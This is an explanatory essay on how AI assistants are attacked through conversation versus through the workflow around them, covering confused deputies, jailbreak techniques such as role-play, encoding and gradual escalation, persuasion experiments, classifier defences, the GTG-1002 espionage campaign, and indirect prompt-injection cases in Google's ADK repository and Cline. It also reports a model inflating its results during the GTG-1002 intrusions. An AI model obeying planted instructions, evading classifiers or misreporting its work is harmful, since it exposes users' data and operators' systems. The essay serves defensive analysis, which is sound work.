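# How attacks on an AI assistant's conversation differ from attacks on the workflow around it

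## How an assistant turns a request into an action, and whose authority it uses

An AI assistant is a language model together with the software that lets it read data and act, for example by searching a file store, sending mail, updating a record or paying an invoice. When it takes several steps on its own, people usually call it an agent. A model that only produces text can do harm only through that text, but an assistant can also move files and money, using permissions that somebody gave it.

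An attacker can therefore manipulate the model or exploit the workflow around it. Manipulating the model means using the text it reads to make it say or do something its developers meant it to refuse. The workflow is everything that connects a request to its effect, including the places where requests come in, the accounts, the stored data, the approval steps and the other programs. An attacker who exploits the workflow may not need to mislead the model, because the wrong person can get the data even when the model does exactly what its developers built it to do.

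### The path of one request

In an invented example, an assistant answers mail sent to a company's support mailbox. It would be of little use without access to company files, so the person who set it up connected it to the finance director's account. One morning, the chief financial officer and a stranger each send a message containing the same sentence: "Please send me the latest revenue forecast."

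The mailbox is the entry point. A program collects each new message and starts the assistant. A chat window, a web form or a shared document could also serve as an entry point.

Next, the software assembles a single run of text for the model to read. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each available tool, the message itself and perhaps some earlier correspondence. In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

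The model cannot open a file itself, but it can write a tool call, which is a structured request such as `find_file("latest revenue forecast")`. A program outside the model, called the host, runs the call and returns the result to the model, which may then write a second call, such as `send_mail(to=..., attachment=...)`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts any such request as a tool invocation if it causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute or transmit something, so reading the forecast counts as well as sending it.

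Before sending a call, the host attaches a credential, which is a key, password or token that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. In this company it is the finance director's token, and the model never needs access to it. The file store checks the token, confirms that the director may read the forecast, and returns the forecast. The mail service checks a separate token and sends the message.

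In the two runs, the call that reads the forecast can be identical, with the same credential attached, so the file store receives nothing that distinguishes the chief financial officer's request from the stranger's. The call that sends the forecast differs only in the address. The only record of who asked is the "From" line in the text the model read, which is not passed on.

### Authentication and authorisation

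*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. The chief financial officer can be a principal, and so can the company or a program with its own account. The requester is the principal who actually asked for the action. In the mailbox example, the requester is the chief financial officer in one run and the stranger in the other, but the finance director's account carries out the action both times.

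Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorisation decides whether a given principal may have a given action done to a given resource in a given context. The mailbox example shows how they differ. If the stranger is a real supplier writing from an address that the company's mail server has verified, authentication has succeeded, but he still has no right to the forecast. If someone instead forges the chief financial officer's address, the forecast goes to the wrong person because nobody established who was asking, even though the company's rule about who may have it is sound.

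Surapani and colleagues make the same point about the assistant itself. Knowing which agent sent a call does not establish whether that agent may take this action for this person. A plain API key, the simplest kind of credential, doesn't even identify the agent. The service accepts any caller that has the key, so it cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one.

Saltzer and Schroeder picture a protected object as sitting behind a wall, with a guard at the door who checks something the visitor has against something the guard knows. The mailbox assistant always has what the guard requires. Their best-known rule, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and they conclude from it that designers must find a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The file store checks every read, but it identifies only the account that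 delivered the request, and the request came from someone else.

They also use the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals may use. The company has unintentionally turned its finance director's account into a protection group whose members include everyone who knows the support address.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described this fault in a program with no intelligence. His story, which he calls "nearly true", took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory named SYSX. Staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in the same directory, so they gave it permission to write to files in SYSX.

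The billing records were in SYSX too. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each:

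- The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there.
- It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when somebody added the licence. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

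Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would then have had no token for it to pass to the compiler, and the file's name alone would not have been enough to open it.

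The mailbox assistant is in a weaker position than Hardy's compiler, which ran with its user's authority as well as its own. The assistant has only the director's token and no authority from the chief financial officer or the stranger, so it cannot choose to act under a different authority, however good the model's judgement.

The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show the fault in a modern setting. A patient logs in as patient 1 and chats with the assistant, which has a tool that fetches medical histories by patient number. The model fills in the number, and the tool returns the matching record. When patient 1 asked for another patient's history, the assistant provided it. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the current patient's records, and the same request failed. Next, Quarkslab sent the assistant a web page about a diabetes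 study, with a request for everything on patient 2 hidden in a comment, and the assistant printed patient 2's record.

A check in the tool's own code, outside the model, stopped the leak by comparing the patient number with the login session. It still worked after Quarkslab restored the weaker system prompt. The test used a home-made application running on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed today. A newer model might well ignore the hidden comment, but the first system prompt did not include the logged-in patient's number, and a more intelligent model could not make up for that missing information.

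### Who holds authority, and who attacks it

Surapani and colleagues sort the parties involved in a company's assistant into five layers of principals. Layer 0 is the human user, whose request or consent starts the work and from whom all legitimate authority comes. Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the assistant, selects its tools and supplies its credentials. Layer 2 is the main agent, which breaks the task into steps. Layer 3 holds any sub-agents that take on parts of the task, and layer 4 holds the tools, such as file stores, databases and mail services. Authority should narrow from each layer to the next, so a sub-agent that summarises a document should not inherit the power to send it.

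Surapani and colleagues also keep two maps of the same system. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records provenance, meaning where each piece of data or instruction came from and where it can flow. In the mailbox example, the first map has a line from the finance director through the company to the assistant and on to the file store. The chief financial officer appears only on the second map, as the author of a message, in the same position as the stranger. Surapani and colleagues want the decision at each tool call to draw on both maps, but in the mailbox example only the first affects what the file store does.

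Whether any of this is secure depends on whom the company is worried about. A threat model writes that down. It states the attacker's position, means and goal, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. The positions that Surapani and colleagues consider include a user who asks for more than she may have, an outsider who controls a page or message that the assistant will read, a tool provider who misdescribes the tool, and an insider who hands out credentials that are too broad. For the means, NIST distinguishes query access, where the attacker can put questions to the model, from resource control, where the attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will take in. (Control over the training data or over the model itself would be stronger still.)

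The stranger in the example is outside the company, can only send mail, and wants the forecast. The company trusts its mail server, its file store and the host program, but has no reason to trust incoming text. Surapani and colleagues say it shouldn't trust the model either. They assume that models are unreliable judges of permission, though not that they are malicious. In their view, a model's output may inform an authorisation decision but can never be the decision itself.

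### Three questions that separate the attacks

Most attacks on assistants can be classified by who wrote the instruction, whether the model departed from its intended behaviour, and whose permissions the action used.

| Attack | Who wrote the instruction? | Did the model depart from its intended behaviour? | Whose permissions did the action use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation attack (a jailbreak, for instance) | The attacker, talking to the model | Yes | The assistant's, or none if the harm lies in the text itself |
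| Indirect prompt injection | The attacker, inside content that the assistant reads for someone else | Yes | Those the assistant holds for the person it is working for |
| Pure workflow attack | Often the attacker, in a request that looks ordinary | No | Those of someone other than the requester |

All three attacks can happen at the same mailbox. If the system prompt forbids sending forecasts to outsiders and the stranger persuades the model to break that rule, that is a conversation attack. If he hides an instruction in an invoice and the director later asks the assistant to summarise the invoice, that is indirect prompt injection. If he sends the one polite sentence and gets the forecast, that is a pure workflow attack, of the kind called workflow identity hijacking.

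The second question can be answered only if someone has decided what the assistant is supposed to do. If the company told it to send forecasts only to executives, sending one to a stranger would be a departure from the intended behaviour. If the instructions don't specify who may ask, a model that sends the forecast has followed them. Many real cases will fall somewhere between these two.

Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. An article that the security vendor Reco contributed to The Hacker News counts prompt injections hidden in code repositories as attacks on the workflow because they leave the model's algorithms intact. They do, but this classification groups attacks in which the model follows a planted command with attacks in which it follows a normal request. Training a model to ignore planted commands does not prevent the second kind.

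The standard taxonomies disagree even about jailbreaks. In the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, dated March 2025, a direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user, and a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. NIST defines prompt injection by its mechanism, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The injection is direct if the primary user does it and indirect if the attacker works through a resource that the model takes in. A single message can meet the definitions of both jailbreak and prompt injection, and NIST gives the example of an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

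OWASP, a community project that publishes ranked lists of security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. In 2025, OWASP treated it as the special case in which the model drops its safety rules entirely, according to a summary in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2026), published in August, appears to keep this classification, since the listing by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, puts direct and indirect jailbreaks in the prompt injection row. Prompt injection is still ranked first, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and now also covers attacks across media and injected text that persists in an assistant's memory.

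A support mailbox fits neither scheme well. In NIST's terms, a hostile message is a direct attack if the person who writes in is the primary user, but an indirect one if the assistant works for the company and only reads the message. The stranger's polite sentence doesn't override any instruction, so it is hard to call it prompt injection. NIST's broad class of direct prompting attacks might cover it, since NIST observes that a model will sometimes reveal private information to someone who simply asks. Even then, the label records who asked and through which channel, but not whose permissions the action used.

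TechFeed reports that the leaders of the OWASP project now advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build its surroundings so that a compromised model can do little damage. That is good advice for the first two rows of the table but incomplete for the third, where nobody has fooled the model. In that case, a file store that accepts the director's token will release the forecast to whoever is asking.

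## Attacks made by talking to the model

In a conversation attack, the attacker is the user. He writes the messages, reads each answer, and can keep trying until he loses his account or runs out of money. He doesn't need anyone else's files or permissions, because he wants something the model itself can supply. This may be an explanation that the developer trained the model to withhold, or skilled work that the model should refuse to do, such as finding a way into a computer network.

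### Why a model can be talked out of a refusal

A language model first learns to continue text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which makes it more likely to decline similar ones. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than the output of code that checks each request against a list of forbidden subjects. This tendency weakens as requests become less like those in the training, while the tendency to follow instructions remains. Business Standard's *Explained*, an overview of jailbreaking, describes the attacks as exploiting the gap between these two tendencies.

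One method is role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character or professional supposedly exempt from the usual limits. Users can also disguise a request by translating it, spelling it oddly, encoding it, or splitting a harmful question into pieces for the model to reassemble. In gradual escalation, the user starts with innocent questions and asks each time for slightly more than the model has already given, so that no single message looks like the request the model would have refused. Microsoft said that one such technique, which it calls Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Business Standard. Some attackers also fill the conversation with invented examples of an assistant complying, which gives the model a pattern to continue.

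Disguising an attack can make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions, first normally and then under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker without training may therefore get a wrong answer and not know it. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

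### An experiment on persuasion

Persuasion takes no technical skill. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, with or without one of seven persuasion techniques that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in people. The techniques raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

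That left open whether newer models, which reason before they answer, would do better. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with requests for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven techniques, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model graded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its grades had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

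Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The results for each technique were:

| Technique | What the prompt adds | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A claim of shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The backing of a respected expert | 25% | 35% |
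| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% |

All 21 pairings of model and technique showed a rise, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. However, the percentages don't show how often these models give dangerous help, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain.

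The control column is interesting too. Prompts without the technique still produced compliance rates from 19% to 57%, so the choice of framing mattered about as much as the strongest technique did. The result for commitment also has a rival explanation. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the model has already explained how to make a related substance before the real request arrives, while the control has no earlier exchange. The model may simply be continuing the conversation. (That is also how gradual escalation works, so the result is no less worrying.)

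Meincke and colleagues' best guess is that persuasion works because the models learned from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and because human raters then rewarded polite and cooperative answers. Reasoning did not remove the effect, although the models sometimes spotted the tactic. One wrote in its reasoning trace, "The user is trying to butter me up". The average rise was 16 percentage points, compared with almost 40 in 2025, but the new study also left out the easy request for an insult, so reasoning can't explain the whole difference.

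### Classifiers around the model

Because a user may persuade the model not to refuse, some developers add defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. An input classifier scores what the user writes, an output classifier scores what the model writes, and either can stop the exchange. Developers can also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse across many conversations and close an account that shows them.

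Anthropic's first published system of this kind dates from January 2025 and was designed to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines these as prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain. Someone without training would need reliable help with nearly all of the many steps in making a chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once would be much less useful to them than a universal one.

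The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated examples of both kinds, and the researchers varied them by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods, then trained the classifiers on them. The output classifier scores an answer at every token (a word or part of a word), so it can cut the answer off midway.

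Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests on an improved version, which these people had not attacked. It refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

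Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in the design. The input classifier could miss a harmful question split up across a long text, and the output classifier could miss an answer written in substitute words that made sense only next to the question. To address these weaknesses, they used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation, so they looked for a first check that would need little computation and send only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier.

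In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. As the guarded model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

`p = σ(w·ψ + b)`

Here ψ is the list of activations, w and b are the learned weights and offset, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

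Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuild of the older design. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
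| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result, but the improvement in refusal rate is modest. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. These figures include requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rates of false refusals are lower.

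It is harder to say how much more secure the final version is. At the older design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious breaches on average, but would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the usual detail. But nobody in the bounty programme found a full universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

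### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute attacks the safeguards of the most capable models and shares its findings with developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads its red team, reported that every such model could still be broken, though for some the time required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Protection also varied by subject, and breaking it took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort.

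In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared developers in July 2026. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

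| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit and little expertise, and that it withheld some attacks. A zero means only that a model withstood these particular attacks. Still, the gap between the models is too large for the method to explain, and an attacker refused by one model can always try another.

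Strong resistance to jailbreaks makes a model less useful to honest users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still won't produce anything dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

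Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

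A security engineer and an attacker can ask for the same vulnerability in the same words, which is part of the difficulty. Anthropic partly gets around this by offering the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. This lets it decide based on who is asking, which the classifiers can't do. When the government barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

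### The GTG-1002 campaign

A group of spies had already exploited this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

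The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Their software, built around Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the instances lacked the wider context that would have shown it was part of an intrusion.

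People approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The model sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the report names no victims who could confirm it.

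The operators combined role-play with a divided request, spreading the parts across many sessions, so even a classifier that checks a whole exchange would find only one plausible job. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Account monitoring is meant to catch such patterns, but the detection came too late to prevent every intrusion. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

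A check of who was asking could have passed every time, because the operators used accounts they controlled. They misdescribed their purpose, and Claude had only their word that the targets had agreed to a test. Anthropic could have demanded proof of that agreement, which would have been a real authorisation check and might well have stopped this group. But a genuine security firm with a genuine contract can also ask for something too dangerous to provide, so somebody still has to judge the help itself. (The operators did use other people's authority inside the victims' networks, where services accepted stolen credentials, but nobody had given those credentials to the assistant.)

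The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important score is capability gain, which runs from zero to three. A jailbreak scores zero if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and three if it makes the model about as useful to an attacker as it would be without safeguards.

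The stranger who writes to the support mailbox asking for the revenue forecast would gain no capability from it. Conversation defences check whether help is harmful, and sending a company's forecast to its chief financial officer is harmless. The stranger has no right to the forecast, but he asks for it in exactly the same words as the officer would.

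## Instructions planted in content the assistant reads

Indirect prompt injection shares features with both kinds of attack. The planted instructions manipulate the model, as in a conversation attack, although the attacker may never talk to the assistant. The damage comes through someone else's permissions, as in a workflow attack.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed that the attacker would be the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated attacks by third parties on Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant, code-completion tools, and their own test applications. Bing's assistant could read whatever page the user had open in the browser, and instructions on the page affected it even when the user couldn't see them.

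An attacker can plant instructions where the assistant may find them, such as on a website that ranks well in searches or in code that other programmers import. He can also email them or trick users into pasting them in. Greshake and colleagues also describe two-stage attacks, in which a short instruction gets the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, leaving less to notice in the original page.

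### From planted text to effect

The support mailbox example shows how each step leads to the next. Suppose the stranger sends an invoice instead of asking for the revenue forecast.

1. Planted text: at the foot of the invoice, in white type, the stranger has written that anyone processing it must first send the latest revenue forecast to his address.
2. Retrieval: the finance director asks the assistant to summarise the week's invoices. The assistant opens the file, and the host adds all of its text to what the model reads, including the white type.
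3. Changed plan: the model was going to write a summary. It takes the planted sentence as part of the job and adds two steps, finding the forecast and sending it.
4. Tool call: the model writes both calls, and the host attaches the director's tokens.
5. Effect: the file store confirms that the director may read the forecast, and the mail service sends it. The director gets an accurate summary and may notice nothing.

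The director did start the task, so a system that correctly recorded who had asked for it would still have let the forecast go out. To stop this attack, the company would also have needed to know that the instruction to send the forecast came from the invoice.

The attacker may not have to work out the details, either. Greshake and colleagues observed that a model could sometimes carry out an attacker's goal from a general description. More capable models should be better at this, if they follow the planted instruction at all.

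A planted instruction can also take effect much later. Some assistants save notes from one session to use in the next, and an instruction that gets into those notes will reappear as if it were the assistant's own record. Surapani and colleagues cite a finding by Patlan and colleagues that agents can be more vulnerable to such entries than to direct injections, because the model treats them as established context. Planted documents in a company's searchable library can affect every later session that retrieves them. Lee and colleagues demonstrated that an instruction can also copy itself from one agent to the next when agents read each other's output.

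### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers have faced a similar problem called SQL injection. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database command by pasting the visitor's text into a template. A visitor who types part of a command in SQL, the database's language, can then get the database to run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command separately from the visitor's text, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

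In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C argues that it is dangerous to hope for a fix like the parameterised query. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. This looks like data running as an instruction, but the model has no separate machinery for instructions. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so developers can't separate instructions from data as a parameterised query does. They can mark the untrusted parts of the prompt or train the model to give them less weight, but David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

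Models can still learn the distinction to some extent. Developers train them to rank the operator's instructions above the user's and both above retrieved text, and recent models ignore most planted instructions. But training only makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection even on inputs that nobody has thought of. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

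He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but he doesn't think they can repair a language model, so they should limit what it can do. Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the text the model reads also controls every tool it can call. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

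David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading the stranger's invoice would then lose access to the forecast, which would have stopped the attack. But the rule depends on knowing whose text the model is reading, and an email's "From" line is weak evidence of that.

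### Google's Agent Development Kit repository

The Agent Development Kit is Google's software for building agents. Its Python code is in a public repository on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change. Google used agents to help with both.

In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026), of the security company Pillar Security, describes how a stranger could use one of these agents to start another. The first agent, which was open to the public, read new pull requests and could look up their details, label them and comment on them. The second agent, which was for maintainers, started only when a comment began with a trigger word and came from somebody with a trusted role in the project. It took the rest of the comment as its instructions.

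The public agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account called adk-bot, which had the trusted role of collaborator. Lisichkin realised that if he got the agent to write the trigger word, GitHub would treat the comment as a collaborator's.

Lisichkin built a copy of the setup in his own test project. The model ignored his first attempt, apparently because its instructions were to check contributions against the project's guidelines and his text had nothing to do with them. He then presented the request as a routine step in those guidelines, which was to post a comment handing the change over to an automated reviewer. The agent posted the comment. The workflow confirmed that the comment came from a trusted account and started the second agent with Lisichkin's text as its prompt.

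The check worked as designed and correctly confirmed that the trusted account had posted the comment. But the maintainers had meant it to confirm that one of them wanted the second agent to run. It could not do that, because they shared the account with a program that takes suggestions from strangers.

Once started, the second agent could run any shell command, because nobody had restricted its tools. Its token did not allow pushing code, but it did allow editing other people's comments and submitting reviews, so an attacker could have made a malicious change look as if the project had already approved it. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, but it credited Lisichkin and tightened the repository's settings.

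Within days of the first discovery, the repository gained another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues filed by the public, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account posted a command. The first could post that command as adk-bot. The consequences looked worse than before because the second agent's machine held adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project. A rule limited the second agent to two programs, but one of them could launch others, so Lisichkin could run arbitrary commands and extract the token in his test.

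He couldn't tell from outside how much that token allowed. Google later said the impact was reduced because code had to pass a further internal review before reaching the codebase. It confirmed a fix in July 2026. Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. He demonstrated the full chain only in copies, though another researcher had already made the live public agent print text that researcher chose.

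### The Cline release

An attacker did reach the users of Cline, an open-source programming assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to give a first response to new issues. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

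In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could use that title to reach Cline's users. A suitably worded title could get the agent to install the attacker's package, which would run the attacker's code during installation. The job had narrow permissions and couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (files that jobs keep to save time) with the job that published a test release every night. The attacker's code could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing tokens, which also worked for its main releases.

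The model is involved only at the start of this chain, when it installs the package. The rest is a conventional attack on a software build system, which good judgement by the model would not have interrupted.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting a substantive answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to its own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, somebody used the token it should have deleted to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool. The only substantive change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's machine. The version stayed up for about eight hours. Users suffered little harm because OpenClaw is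 legitimate software, but whoever held the token could have published malware instead.

Nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, but two findings fit the path Khan had described. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account that did not belong to Khan had opened it on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published, with an injected title copied from a test repository that Khan had left public. Khan found that some nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in the way they fail when someone misuses his cache-poisoning tool.

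Rizwan's lesson, which is close to David C's rule, is that letting a model run shell commands while it reads untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. But both cases show that a designer who looks only at the agent's own tools will underestimate the risk. Permission to post a comment is harmless until another agent treats the comment as an order. Cline's agent had no publishing token, but a job that ran hours later did. When designers assess the worst case, they have to include what other programs will do with the agent's output.

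### How often current models give in

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents by planting text. Its report, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), covers 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

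The competition has continued through 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition's scenarios test for irreversible harm, including leaked private data, deleted data and unintended payments. Anthropic also worked with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes on a fixed benchmark. TechFeed reports that the benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, and that it replaced an older one on which Claude models scored close to the best possible result.

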